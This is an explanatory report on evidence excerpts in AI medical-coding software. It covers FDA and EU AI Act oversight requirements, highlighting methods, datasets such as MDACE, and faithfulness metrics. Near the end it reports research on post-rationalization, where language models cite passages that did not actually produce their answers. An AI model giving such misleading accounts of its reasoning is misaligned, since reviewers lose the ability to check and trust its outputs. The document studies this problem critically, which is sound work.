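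A well-calibrated score of 0.93 would still mean that about seven in 100 such suggestions are wrong, and the reviewer would need the record to find out which. The score also doesn't rule out other codes, because many systems score each code separately. Z86.73 could have a score of 0.95 for the same line, and if the screen showed only I63.9, the reviewer wouldn't know that the software had rated another code higher.

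### The FDA's test for clinical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to software that helps clinicians make decisions. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. The current interpretation is in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

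- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health care professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

For the last criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, the data and methods behind it, and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and any known gaps, such as missing or corrupted data. FDA also suggests showing how the software applied its logic to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a practice guideline.

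Much of this applies to coding. Validation results would help explain the 0.93, and a list of missing data would include the unread scan. The index entry that leads from "history of stroke" to Z86.73 is the coding equivalent of matching a patient to a guideline. FDA warns against overloading users and recommends putting the information that matters most to the decision first. A coding screen could start with the full sentence, its author and date, and the alternative codes, with the rest one click away.

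FDA's test is whether clinicians can check a recommendation, and it doesn't require them to make their own decision first. FDA says that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the user is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. A commentary in the National Law Review warns that "time-critical" could describe many health care settings.

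Medical coding is rarely urgent in this sense, but coders can be just as short of time. A coder with eight minutes for a case and 20 suggestions has 24 seconds for each, even without looking for missing codes. By contrast, FDA's example of software that can pass is a tool that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, and FDA assumes its user has enough time and training to understand the underlying guidelines. The example is in Innolitics' transcript of the guidance, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026).

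### Does the test cover coding software?

Software that only suggests billing codes doesn't have to pass FDA's test, because the Cures Act has a separate exclusion for administrative support of a health care facility, which includes processing claims or billing information. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) quotes the provision. FDA's undated list *Examples of Software Functions That Are NOT Medical Devices* includes apps that "determine billing codes like ICD-9", an older version of the classification. Professional coders also don't meet the test's definition of a user. FDA defines a health care professional as someone licensed, registered or certified to administer health care, and a coding certificate doesn't qualify a person to do that.

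However, the exclusion applies to each function of a product separately. A program that suggests codes might also prompt a doctor to consider heart failure. That prompt is about a diagnosis, so FDA could assess it under the four criteria. The developer would then have a regulatory reason to show the doctor the basis for the prompt, but no such reason to show the coder the basis for the resulting code.

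### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) deals with human review more directly. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements go beyond displaying evidence. A reviewer who can read the whole note but can't remove I63.9 from the claim has no real control over the result. Like FDA's test, Article 14 doesn't require people to decide before they see the output.

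FDA also discusses automation bias and describes two kinds of error that result from it, following wrong advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared. In coding, a reviewer might wrongly accept I63.9, or miss a condition that the software never suggested. Better evidence beside each suggestion would mainly help reviewers catch wrong codes, because a condition the software never suggested has no excerpt to check.

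Ordinary coding software probably falls outside Article 14. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk mainly when it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. A system can also be high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III. The annex covers assessing individuals for risk and pricing in life and health insurance, and deciding on behalf of public authorities who is eligible for essential services such as health care. It doesn't list suggesting medical codes for billing or statistics.

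Whether a system is high-risk could depend on its purpose. If an insurer used AI to set an individual's premium partly from diagnosis codes, the pricing system could be high-risk even though the coding software was not. A false acute stroke code might then affect the premium, and a person overseeing the price would be unlikely to notice the error without access to the original note. A hospital that wants ordinary coding software to display particular information will usually have to ask for it in the contract.

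### What vendors describe

Amazon's Comprehend Medical is a cloud service that developers can build into their own products. According to its documentation, it finds medical conditions in a text and returns the exact words, their position, and possible ICD-10-CM codes with descriptions. It can also mark a condition as negated or as belonging to a family member. It gives one score for detecting the condition and another for each possible code, so a screen that displays a single number should make clear which score it is.

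This output covers part of what the reviewer needs in the stroke case. The position of the words lets a developer show the surrounding text, and the list of codes can include alternatives. The service works only from the text it receives, so the developer has to add the author, the date, the encounter and any unread documents from the hospital's system. The coding rule and the evidence against each code would also have to come from elsewhere. Amazon advises customers to have trained people review the results when accuracy is important.

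RapidClaims' reference page for Z86.73 provides other information a reviewer needs, including the code's full title, the terms that belong under it and the codes that can't accompany it. The page is the same for every patient, so a reviewer still has to compare it with the patient's record. Corti's method finds evidence and then looks up the term in the index, which produces material that could help with this comparison if the screen displays it.

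A hospital can check a vendor's description by asking for a demonstration with a short invented note like the one about the 2019 stroke. The vendor should run the note once as an office visit and once as an inpatient stay, then change "no residual deficits" to "left arm still weak" and "history of stroke" to "probable stroke". The hospital can see whether the suggested code changes correctly and whether a coder could spot a wrong one from the screen. The hospital should also add a scanned page that the software can't read and check whether the screen shows that the page wasn't read.

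## How does a system find the passage it shows?

In the stroke example, the screen showed one highlighted word, "stroke", beside the code I63.9. Software can produce that highlight in several ways. Older systems choose the code first and then calculate which words in the note affected the choice. Newer systems use large language models, which either copy a passage from the note before choosing a code, or start from a code and look for text to justify it. The reviewer sees much the same screen in each case, but the typical errors differ. Older systems can highlight half a word or the name of a drug, while language models can display a phrase the doctor never wrote.

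### Attention: separate weights for each code

Label-wise attention, which the CAML model introduced in 2018, begins by splitting the note into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and the words around it. Each code also has a vector, called its query vector, which the network has learned from past cases. To see how well a token matches a code, the network multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The softmax function then turns these match scores into weights that add up to 1:

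weight of token j for code l = exp(u_l · t_j) / Σ_k exp(u_l · t_k)

Here u_l is the query vector of code l, t_j is the vector of token j, and the sum runs over every token k in the note. The network averages the token vectors with these weights and calculates the code's probability from that average.

Suppose a note contained only "history of stroke 2019", and its four tokens had match scores of 0.5, 0, 3 and 1 for I63.9. The weights would be 0.06, 0.04, 0.79 and 0.11. If the software highlights every token with a weight above 0.5, the reviewer sees only "stroke". Z86.73 has a different query vector, so the four words would get different weights for that code, perhaps with more on "history".

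*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) describes two of CAML's successors. LAAT (2020) processes the note in both directions, and PLM-ICD (2022) adds a pretrained language model. Attention was attractive because it needed no extra work from coders. Developers could train a network on notes and their codes alone, and the network produced the attention weights as part of each prediction.

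A highlighted word's vector can carry information from text outside the highlight, because each token's vector also reflects its neighbours. When the screen highlights only "stroke", the vector for that word may include information from "history of". The next section discusses faithfulness, or whether attention weights show what really determined a code.

### Gradients: how much each word moves the score

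A gradient measures how much a code's score would change if a token's vector changed slightly. The Input×Gradient method multiplies each number in the token's vector by the matching number in the gradient, then combines the products into one value for the token. For example, if "stroke" had the two-number vector (2, −1) and the gradient (0.3, 0.4), the products would be 0.6 and −0.4, and the token's value would be the length of the vector they form, √(0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.72.

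AttInGrad multiplies this value by the attention weight, so "stroke" would get 0.72 × 0.79 = 0.57. A token needs a high score on both measures to be highlighted. Joakim Edin, later one of Symphony's developers, and his co-authors found in 2024 that AttInGrad outperformed other gradient methods and methods that remove words and rerun the model. Removing words is also slow on notes with thousands of words.

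The length of a vector is never negative, so the final value doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered the code's score. "2019" might strongly lower the score for I63.9 and still get a high value, so on the screen it would look like support for the code.

*The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) examined what AttInGrad highlights in discharge summaries. For hypertension, it sometimes highlighted "ACE", from the name of a class of blood pressure drugs, along with the diagnosis. For a depressive disorder, it also highlighted "anxiety". These words help with prediction because they often occur with the condition, but a coder couldn't use them to support the code. The method also returned fragments such as "pirin" from "aspirin", and it missed "HYPERBILIRUBINEMIA" in capitals, which the model had split into nine pieces. Beckh and colleagues suggest highlighting whole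 words, which would fix the fragments but wouldn't stop the method from highlighting drug names.

### Learning from passages that coders marked

Attention and gradients can work without examples of good excerpts. In supervised extraction, the developer also trains the model on passages that coders have marked. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues (2023), in *MDACE*, tried this by adding a second penalty to training:

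total loss = coding loss + λ × evidence loss

The coding loss is high when the model predicts the wrong codes. The evidence loss is high when the attention weights differ from the coder's marks, and λ sets how much the evidence loss counts. If a coder marked "history of stroke 2019" and the model put nearly all its weight on "stroke", training would push some of the weight onto the other three words.

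On discharge summaries, supervision modestly raised the F1 score for evidence words, from 36.2% with ordinary attention to 43.0%. CAML's attention scored 21.4%. The accuracy of the codes hardly changed, so the coders' marks improved the display without making the suggestions more reliable.

The supervised model had particular trouble with longer passages. In a sample of 50 passages, it reproduced 30 of the 33 one-word passages exactly but only 3 of the 17 longer ones. It returned "peptic" for "peptic ulcer disease" and "compartment" for "compartment syndrome of left lower extremity". In the second case, the reviewer would not see the side or the part of the body, which can determine the code.

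A system can avoid fragments by choosing whole sentences, so that a reviewer sees "no residual deficits" as well as "stroke". Jiang, Khan and Vasantha (2025), in *Evidence Extraction for Automated Medical Coding*, trained models to label each sentence as containing evidence or not. Of 74,333 sentences, 6,192 contained evidence, about one in 12. Their best model found 69.5% of the evidence sentences, and 53.5% of the sentences it selected contained evidence, for an F1 of 0.604. The method doesn't identify which code a sentence supports, so the software still has to match each sentence to a code.

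### Where the marked passages come from

Few public datasets contain passages marked by experts, because someone has to read each record and link every code to the text that supports it. Spanish researchers released two in 2020, one with 1,000 clinical cases. An English-language dataset, MDACE (MIMIC Documents Annotated with Code Evidence), followed in 2023 and became the usual test of how well systems find these passages.

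For MDACE, professional coders assigned ICD-10 codes from scratch to intensive care records from MIMIC-III and highlighted text for each code. They could consult the original ICD-9 codes. One team of two coded hospital stays and marked sufficient evidence, meaning enough to justify the code. A second team of two coded physicians' services and marked complete evidence, meaning every supporting passage they could find. The second team finished only 52 of the first team's 302 charts.

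Before the main work, both members of each team marked the same three charts independently. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.53 for hospital stays and 0.24 for physicians' services. The coders had often marked the same words in different places or disagreed about whether to code optional symptoms and causes of injury. One coder in the second team also lacked experience. After they discussed the differences, agreement rose above 0.95 in both teams. The earlier scores are a better guide to how differently two people mark a chart on their own.

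Li and colleagues built a newer dataset, RD-IV-10, because MDACE's codes often differ from the ones the hospital originally assigned. This difference makes a model trained on the original codes look worse on MDACE than it otherwise would. In RD-IV-10, medical professionals marked the text that supports the codes already attached to 150 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries, including indirect support such as medications.

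Baksi and colleagues built MedCodER's dataset from synthetic notes of doctor visits, which developers can send to commercial language models without exposing patients' data. They added codes, diagnoses and evidence with the help of a medical coder who had more than 20 years' experience.

| Dataset | Texts | Marked passages | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDACE, hospital stays | 302 charts | 3,934 | 2.2 tokens |
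| MDACE, physicians' services | 52 charts | 5,563 | 2.0 tokens |
| RD-IV-10 | 150 discharge summaries | 5,391 | 5.4 tokens |
| MedCodER | 184 synthetic notes | 737 | Not reported |

MedCodER's set has another 20 notes for later testing.

The quality of the marked passages varies. Some MDACE coders highlighted "effusions" where the full evidence was "bilateral pleural effusions". The annotation tool couldn't join separate pieces of text into one passage, so some marks include unnecessary words and others miss part of the evidence. Beckh and colleagues found a history of smoking for which the marked evidence was only "in the distant past". Software that copied that passage would get a perfect score, but the reviewer couldn't tell from it that the patient had smoked.

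Some codes are also much easier to learn than others. The 133 MDACE passages for ordinary high blood pressure use only eight different wordings, such as "hypertension" and "HTN", while the 20 passages for past nicotine dependence use 19 different wordings. A list of known phrases would find most of the blood pressure passages but few of the nicotine ones.

### Language models that find evidence first

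Large language models have largely replaced attention networks in new work on coding. They can write out a passage and explain how it leads to a code, and they work better on unfamiliar notes. In *From Documents to Spans*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared PLM-ICD with their own model on two tests, using the full code list. On hospital records from MDACE, the F1 scores were close, at 54.8% for PLM-ICD and 57.2% for the newer model. On simulated outpatient visits, PLM-ICD scored 21.0% and the newer model 67.3%. PLM-ICD was trained mostly on records from the same Boston hospital that supplied the MDACE charts.

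The newer model uses span-centric learning, where a span is a short passage of text. Zhang and colleagues first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, small enough for a hospital to run itself, on about 200,000 passages paired with their codes. Some passages came from MIMIC-IV and others from the classification's index and code titles. For codes with too few examples, another language model wrote new passages, and an automatic check rejected those that sounded unnatural or didn't fit the code. The Llama model then learned to process complete notes by training on only 248 documents with evidence marked in them.

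When the trained model reads a new note, it writes a passage, then the code, then the code's official description, and moves on to the next passage. For the 2019 stroke, it should write "history of stroke 2019, no residual deficits" before Z86.73. In a test without the passage pairs, training the model to write evidence first raised its F1 for codes from 36.8% to 43.9%, so finding the passage first can also improve the suggested codes.

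MedCodER also extracts evidence before suggesting a code. A language model lists each disease, the sentences about its diagnosis or treatment, and then a code. The software then searches a database of code descriptions for other codes that fit the disease. A language model ranks all the candidates using only the extracted diseases and evidence. The reviewer can click a button to highlight the passages, and can choose among the top five codes.

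If the first step, extraction, misses a sentence, the ranking step can't use it. The prompt also includes an instruction to leave out sentences about the patient's medical history. This might keep old illnesses out of the list, but in the stroke example it could remove the line that supports Z86.73.

Corti's Symphony also extracts evidence in the first of its four steps. Its developers, Edin and colleagues, treat the extracted mention of a diagnosis or procedure as the evidence for the code that the later steps choose. The highlighted passage is therefore selected before the code, so the screen needs something else to show why the software chose that code over others in the same family.

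Evidence-first prompting can still produce an unhelpful excerpt. Jiang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, an older model, to find evidence in a sentence and then code it. Given a line listing seven past conditions, the model returned the whole line as evidence and attached seven codes. One code was for narrowing of an unspecified carotid artery, although the line gave figures for both the left and right arteries. Professional coders had chosen the code for both sides. The excerpt contained everything needed to catch the error, but a reviewer would have had to find the relevant words among six other conditions.

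### Language models that start from the code

A system can also give a language model a code that has already been chosen and ask for passages that support it. A hospital could add this step to existing coding software without replacing the part that chooses codes. Li and colleagues did this with Google's Gemini 2-Flash. They asked about one code at a time because the model missed passages when given the whole list, so a stay with 15 codes needs 15 requests.

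When the prompt included examples of passages that people had marked, the model's F1 for exact passages rose from 50.3% to 60.5% for ordinary high blood pressure, but only from 9.0% to 13.0% for long-term use of blood thinners. Doctors usually name high blood pressure directly, whereas a record can show the use of blood thinners through many drug names and instructions.

Li and colleagues then used Gemini's passages to train a smaller model that marks passages and assigns their codes together. On a test limited to 50 common codes, the smaller model was better than Gemini at exactly matching the passages people had marked, with an F1 of 26.5% against 18.2%. But it was worse than PLM-ICD at choosing codes, so a developer might use it to find excerpts and another model to suggest codes.

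Choosing the code first and then looking for a passage can make a wrong code look better supported. For example, if the software has already chosen I63.9 and asks a language model for supporting text, the model can return "stroke" even if the code is wrong. The developer can at least allow the model to answer that it found no evidence. In the evidence-first method, the system finds the passage before it chooses the code, but that order alone doesn't prove that the passage determined the code.

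### Checking that the quotation exists

Language models generate text, so a passage that looks like a quotation may differ from the record. The simplest check is exact string matching, in which the software searches the note for the same sequence of characters and rejects or flags the passage if it finds no match. In Zhang and colleagues' test on MDACE, 98.9% of the passages passed.

Most of the failures examined were small changes. The model wrote "Astha" for "Asthma" and "fell from a ladder" for "fall from ladder". In another case it wrote "ventricular fibrillation" where the record had "vtach/vfib arrest". It expanded "vfib" correctly but dropped "vtach", a different heart rhythm, and "arrest". A reviewer who saw only the model's version wouldn't know that anything was missing.

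Approximate matching finds many passages that an exact match would miss because of harmless changes. MedCodER combines fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling, with BM25, a search formula that ranks text by shared words and gives rare words more weight. But a small difference can reverse the meaning. "Residual deficits" differs from "no residual deficits" by three characters out of 20, so a check that accepts 80% similarity would treat them as a match. It is safer to use approximate matching only to find the place in the note and then show the doctor's own words.

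If "stroke" appears under both "family history" and "past medical history", a plain text search won't show which mention the model cited. The software would need to store the passage's position or have the model return enough surrounding text to identify it.

Even a perfect match shows only that the quoted words are in the record. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of their model trained without the 200,000 passage pairs. Slightly more of its quotations (99.3%) appeared word for word in the record, but fewer overlapped with the passages that coders had marked.

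### Scoring an excerpt against a coder's choice

Plausibility is how well an excerpt matches what a human expert would pick. Researchers usually measure it by comparing the software's passage with a coder's. Suppose a coder marks all seven words of "history of stroke 2019, no residual deficits" as evidence for Z86.73. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if the software picks the same seven words. Token-level scores give partial credit by applying precision, recall and F1 to words instead of codes, with the coder's passage as the reference. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of words both chose by the number that either chose.

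| Software's excerpt | Exact match | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stroke" | No | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| "stroke 2019, no residual deficits" | No | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| "history of stroke 2019, no residual deficits" | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Many papers report a hit rate, the share of passages whose intersection over union (IoU) exceeds a threshold. If any overlap counts, an excerpt that shows only "stroke" is a hit, although it can't help a reviewer choose between the codes for a current stroke (I63.9) and a past one (Z86.73). If the IoU must exceed 0.5, the same excerpt is a miss. The higher threshold is more relevant when reviewers see only the excerpt, and the lower one when they use the highlight to find the right part of the note.

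Beckh and colleagues defined a "proximate match" with the second use in mind. The software must find at least one word of every passage the coder marked, and any extra words must lie within ten tokens of a marked passage. Finding "stroke" alone would qualify. A "partial match" misses one of the coder's passages entirely or includes a word from further away.

Some scores also ignore position, so the same words count wherever they occur in the note. This is fairer when a coder marked the first of four identical mentions and the software chose the third. But it can also count a wrong passage as correct when the same words refer to different things. Cheng and colleagues give the example of "hr", which can stand for "hour" or "heart rate". Similarly, "stroke" in the family history would match "stroke" in the patient's own history.

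### How close the excerpts come

On MDACE, recent systems usually highlight something near the right place, but they choose nearly the same words only about half the time.

| System | Any overlap with the coder's passage | IoU above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, full training | 74.5% | 54.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, without passage pairs | 67.1% | 47.0% |
| Edin and colleagues, Symphony | 73.7% | 42.5% |

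Zhang and colleagues tested both versions in the same way, so the first two rows show what the passage pairs added. Symphony's figures come from its developer's own evaluation and cover only the passages for codes it got right. They don't describe the excerpts beside its wrong suggestions, which reviewers most need to question. Symphony gave at least one passage for 98.9% of its correct codes.

Beckh and colleagues reached a similar result with an older type of network and AttInGrad. Their best model, trained on coders' marks, found at least one correct word in roughly 80% of cases. The tests also included codes that the model failed to predict, for which a real screen would show nothing. The tests left out wrongly predicted codes, because MDACE has no marked passages for them.

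The same tests give little reason to judge an excerpt by the code's confidence score. The supervised model gave an average probability of 0.61 to codes with exact excerpts and 0.69 to those with only a partial match. Excerpt length was more informative, since the models were more likely to have missed a code when they highlighted fewer words. But this doesn't show that a short excerpt beside a suggested code is a warning sign.

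MedCodER found between 75% and 82% of the passages its expert had marked, counting partial matches. Between 24% and 30% of the passages it extracted matched the expert's, so a reviewer could see about three unmatched passages for every match. Some of the extra passages might still be useful, since the expert may not have marked every relevant sentence, but Baksi and colleagues attribute the low precision to irrelevant evidence.

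On RD-IV-10, Gemini 2-Flash had a token-level F1 of 30.1%, compared with 4.3% for PLM-ICD's attention. Part of this gap may arise because Li and colleagues highlighted the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights, which can include many weak ones, whereas Cheng and colleagues tuned a cut-off on charts with marked evidence. Gemini's lead is still large, but its low score means that it often chose different words from the annotators.

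These scores probably understate how many excerpts are relevant. MDACE's hospital coders stopped marking once they had sufficient evidence, so a second valid mention can count as an error. Beckh and colleagues checked the cases with no matching position and judged that about half of the excerpts had the same meaning as the coder's passage. Two of them, who had basic medical knowledge, judged this from the words alone, so they couldn't tell whether a mention was under the wrong heading.

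The reference codes can be incomplete too. In one note from Zhang and colleagues, a patient had sprained her wrist by hitting her arm on a pole while playing tennis. Their model coded the sprain, the collision and the tennis, with a correct quotation for each. The reference listed only the sprain, so the other two codes counted as wrong.

### When the note contains no support

Sometimes a system has no good passage to show because the text it reads doesn't contain one. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem when they collected passages from MIMIC-IV. They gave a larger Llama model each discharge summary with one of its assigned codes and asked for text that directly supported the code. The model could answer "No Evidence Found", and did so for 363,639 of 1,765,371 code assignments (20.6%). It found support for 78.2%, and the software couldn't parse the remaining answers.

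This doesn't mean that a fifth of the codes were wrong. The hospital's coders had worked from the full chart, while the researchers had only the discharge summaries. The language model may also have missed some evidence. In RD-IV-10, the medical professionals marked no passage for roughly 7% of the assigned codes. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because those annotators accepted indirect evidence and read only 150 summaries, but 20.6% may still overstate the share of codes with no support of any kind.

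How much evidence a discharge summary leaves out depends on what the coder is billing for. In MDACE, discharge summaries contained 87.3% of the marked passages for hospital stays but only 28.5% of those for physicians' services. Most of the rest came from physicians' notes and radiology reports. A system that reads only the summary would therefore miss most of the evidence a coder might use to bill for physicians' services.

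Missing text also affects training. If a network learns from thousands of notes whose codes have no support in them, it may learn to predict those codes from words that happen to be common in similar cases. Attention can still produce a highlight for such a code, because the weights add up to 1 even when nothing in the note is relevant. A cut-off can leave the excerpt blank, but Beckh and colleagues found few blanks in their tests. If the excerpt were blank, the reviewer would know to check the rest of the chart before accepting the code.

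## When does a convincing excerpt mislead?

A reviewer who sees no excerpt knows to search the chart. A convincing excerpt can end that search too early because it seems to show that an expert would have picked the passage (plausibility), that the passage led the software to the code (faithfulness), and that the record justifies the code (support). Whether a coder may assign the code depends only on support.

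The answers can differ, as some invented office notes show. In each one, the software suggests I50.9, unspecified heart failure.

| Doctor's words | Excerpt on screen | Looks plausible? | Faithful? | Code supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Heart failure, stable on furosemide" | "Heart failure" | Yes | No, the score came mainly from "furosemide" | Yes |
| "Heart failure, stable on furosemide" | "furosemide" | No | Yes | Yes |
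| "Possible heart failure, arrange echocardiogram" | "heart failure" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Leg swelling, start furosemide" | "furosemide" | No | Yes | No |

A reviewer would probably question "furosemide" as grounds for a heart failure code. The excerpt "heart failure", cut from "possible heart failure", is more dangerous because it appears to support the code, even though the outpatient rule forbids coding a possible diagnosis. Plausibility scores don't capture this danger because they exclude wrongly suggested codes.

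A passage that annotators marked as evidence for a code may not support it. For Z79.01, long-term use of anticoagulants, the annotators who worked with Li and colleagues marked "aspirin" and "Plavix" among other drugs. Both are antiplatelet drugs rather than anticoagulants, and ICD-10-CM has separate codes for their long-term use. Software that displayed "aspirin" beside Z79.01 would agree with the annotators but give the reviewer no valid reason to accept the code.

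### Two deletion tests

To measure faithfulness, researchers change the note and run the model again. They either delete the excerpt or delete everything else:

fall on removal = score(full note) − score(note without the excerpt)

fall on keeping = score(full note) − score(excerpt alone)

If the excerpt drove the output, the score should fall a lot when the excerpt is removed (which the research literature calls comprehensiveness) and very little when only the excerpt remains (sufficiency).

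Suppose the model gives I50.9 a score of 0.93 based on the full note. Removing the words "heart failure" lowers the score by only 0.05, to 0.88, and keeping only those words lowers it by 0.52, to 0.41, so the model seems to have relied mostly on other text. Removing "furosemide" and a raised BNP result instead lowers the score by 0.58, to 0.35, while keeping only those two items lowers it by 0.13, to 0.80. This suggests that the model relied mostly on the drug and the lab result.

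Removing an excerpt can also lower the score only slightly if the record repeats the diagnosis elsewhere. If the doctor wrote "heart failure" in the assessment and "CHF" (congestive heart failure) in the problem list, the model can use either. Deleting one mention might lower the score from 0.90 to 0.88, while deleting both lowers it to 0.12. A reviewer who saw only the first result could wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the diagnosis. Keeping "heart failure" and deleting the rest of the record would help reveal the mistake, since the score might stay at 0.90.

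*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this matters with a toy model that reads four words. The paper uses a common version of the removal test, which deletes words one at a time, most important first, and averages how far the model's score has fallen after each deletion. The model adds 0.7 to the score if either of two words is present and 0.3 if either of the other two is. Even with the best possible order, the falls are 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1, an average of 0.6. If the model instead needs both words of each pair, the best average is 0.925. A perfect explanation therefore gets a lower mark when the model's evidence is interchangeable.

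Real models differ in the same way. On one set of short reviews, the highest score any explanation could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each result between the lowest and highest scores possible for that model and text. Finding those limits exactly requires trying every order in which the words can be deleted, and there are 479 million orders for just 12 words. A faster search that keeps only the five best partial orders at each step would still need to run the model about 13 million times for one code in a discharge summary of median length.

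Both tests also give the model notes unlike those in its training data, either with gaps in them or reduced to two words. Part of any fall may come from that difference.

### How faithful are the highlights of coding models?

Li and colleagues ran both tests on CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD, the three attention-based networks from the previous section. They measured the change in precision among each model's top eight codes on the full code list and its top five on a list of 50 codes. When PLM-ICD was given only the 200 tokens it weighted most heavily, its precision fell by about 25% on the full list and 10% on the short one. Those tokens made up 11–16% of the text, so the model kept most of its precision with only a small part of the note.

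That result is little evidence about the highlights on a coder's screen, because two hundred tokens is a long paragraph and the passages that experts mark average two to five tokens. Precision over several codes also doesn't measure changes in a single code's score, which could fall sharply while the model still ranked that code among the top eight.

When the highlighted words were removed, LAAT lost the most precision. PLM-ICD lost less, in some tests even less than the older CAML. Li and colleagues attribute this to PLM-ICD's pretraining, which helps it find relevant information in the remaining text. This is good for accuracy, but it also means that the highlights don't show everything that can lead the model to a code. Because precision can fall further in some models than in others, LAAT's larger loss doesn't prove that its highlights are the most faithful.

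Faithful highlights can also be poor evidence. *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Maistro and colleagues, 2024) introduced AttInGrad, which scored best on both faithfulness and plausibility but highlighted "ACE" for high blood pressure. If the model had learned to associate the drug with the disease, that highlight accurately showed what influenced the model without helping the coder.

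Gemini's excerpts were the most plausible in Li and colleagues' comparison, but Gemini played no part in choosing the codes, so its excerpts can't show why another model chose them.

### Citations added after the answer

A language model that writes both the code and the quotation can select the code first and then find a quotation to support it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They consider a citation faithful only if the model received the cited document and the document both supports the statement and causally affected it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can cite a document confirming this without having used the document. The citation is correct, but a reader can't tell from it where the answer came from.

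Wallat and colleagues report that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a similar experiment with better controls and found lower rates. They asked a model general-knowledge questions and gave it five passages for each. They then copied four words from its answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger to support its answer about who played the Joker. After they copied four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited the plot summary instead, although the Ledger article was still available.

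The citation moved to the altered passage for 14.8% of statements on one set of Wikipedia questions, 14.0% and 9.1% on two others, and 2.9% on a set of web questions. Three other models that developers had trained from the same base model did no better overall. Their training rewarded correct answers, which does not by itself encourage honest citation.

The controls matter because a raw rate can badly mislead. In one version of the test, Khan and Bhuyan planted the words in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage in 79–90% of cases, but it had cited it every time before the change, so the planted words didn't raise the rate. The 57% and the 14.8% come from different models and scoring rules, so they don't show that citations improved between 2024 and 2026.

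Neither figure is a rate for medical coding. Khan and Bhuyan tested small models based on a 2024 release, and a citation that stayed in place wasn't necessarily faithful. The mechanism would also differ in medical coding, because a model can't know a patient's diagnosis from its training data, but it could infer heart failure from furosemide and then quote "heart failure" from the family history.

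### Does a reviewer need faithfulness?

For a single code, there is a good case that the reviewer doesn't need an excerpt that shows why the software suggested it. If the doctor wrote "heart failure, stable on furosemide" in the assessment, a coder can assign I50.9 even if the software arrived at it from the drug alone. A RADV auditor checks the record, not how the software reached the code. The coder would learn more about the code from the unfaithful excerpt "heart failure, stable" than from the faithful excerpt "furosemide".

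This argument depends on the reviewer checking the passage properly, and Wallat and colleagues doubt that this is always practical. In medical question answering, they note, the source documents are complex and a simple fact check can be difficult. A busy reviewer may treat the mere presence of an excerpt as evidence that the code is right. How reliable that evidence is depends on how often the software finds an excerpt for a wrong code.

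Suppose 70 of 100 suggestions are right, and the software finds a presentable passage for 95% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. It shows 66.5 excerpts for right codes and 18 for wrong ones, so a suggestion with an excerpt has a 79% chance of being right, only nine percentage points above the original 70%. If the software also found a presentable passage for 95% of the wrong codes, the reviewer would learn nothing from an excerpt without reading it in context.

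Faithful excerpts also help coders spot repeated errors. A model that relies on furosemide will suggest heart failure for patients who take the drug for kidney or liver disease. If the screen showed "furosemide" each time, coders would soon notice the pattern. If a second program instead showed the most convincing phrase in the note, coders might correct a few cases without learning what the errors had in common.

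Developers need the same information to diagnose failures. In *Integrating Confidence, Difficulty, and Language Model Calibration for Better Explainability*, Popescu, Roitero and Della Mea studied a model that identifies the underlying cause of death from coded death certificates with 99% accuracy. They highlighted the words that most influenced its wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. A coder who reads the relevant part of the record can work without that information, but a hospital needs it to decide whether to trust the software with unreviewed cases.

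### Accurate quotations that don't support the code

An excerpt can match the record word for word and still support a wrong code. Negation is the simplest case. In "negative for embolism or pneumonia", "negative for" applies to both diseases, so an excerpt that shows only "pneumonia", or even "or pneumonia", reverses the meaning. The qualifying words can also come after the disease, as in "pulmonary embolism cannot be excluded", an example from *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026).

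Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the certainty of conditions in 500 snippets. Its F1 was 94.6% for conditions that were clearly absent but 67.0% for those that were "possible", which it had trouble separating from neighbouring levels such as "probable". Confusing "possible" with "probable" does no harm for US coders, because the same rule covers both. The test had no category for conditions that were definitely present, so it didn't measure how well the model separates "possible pneumonia" from "pneumonia", the distinction an outpatient coder needs.

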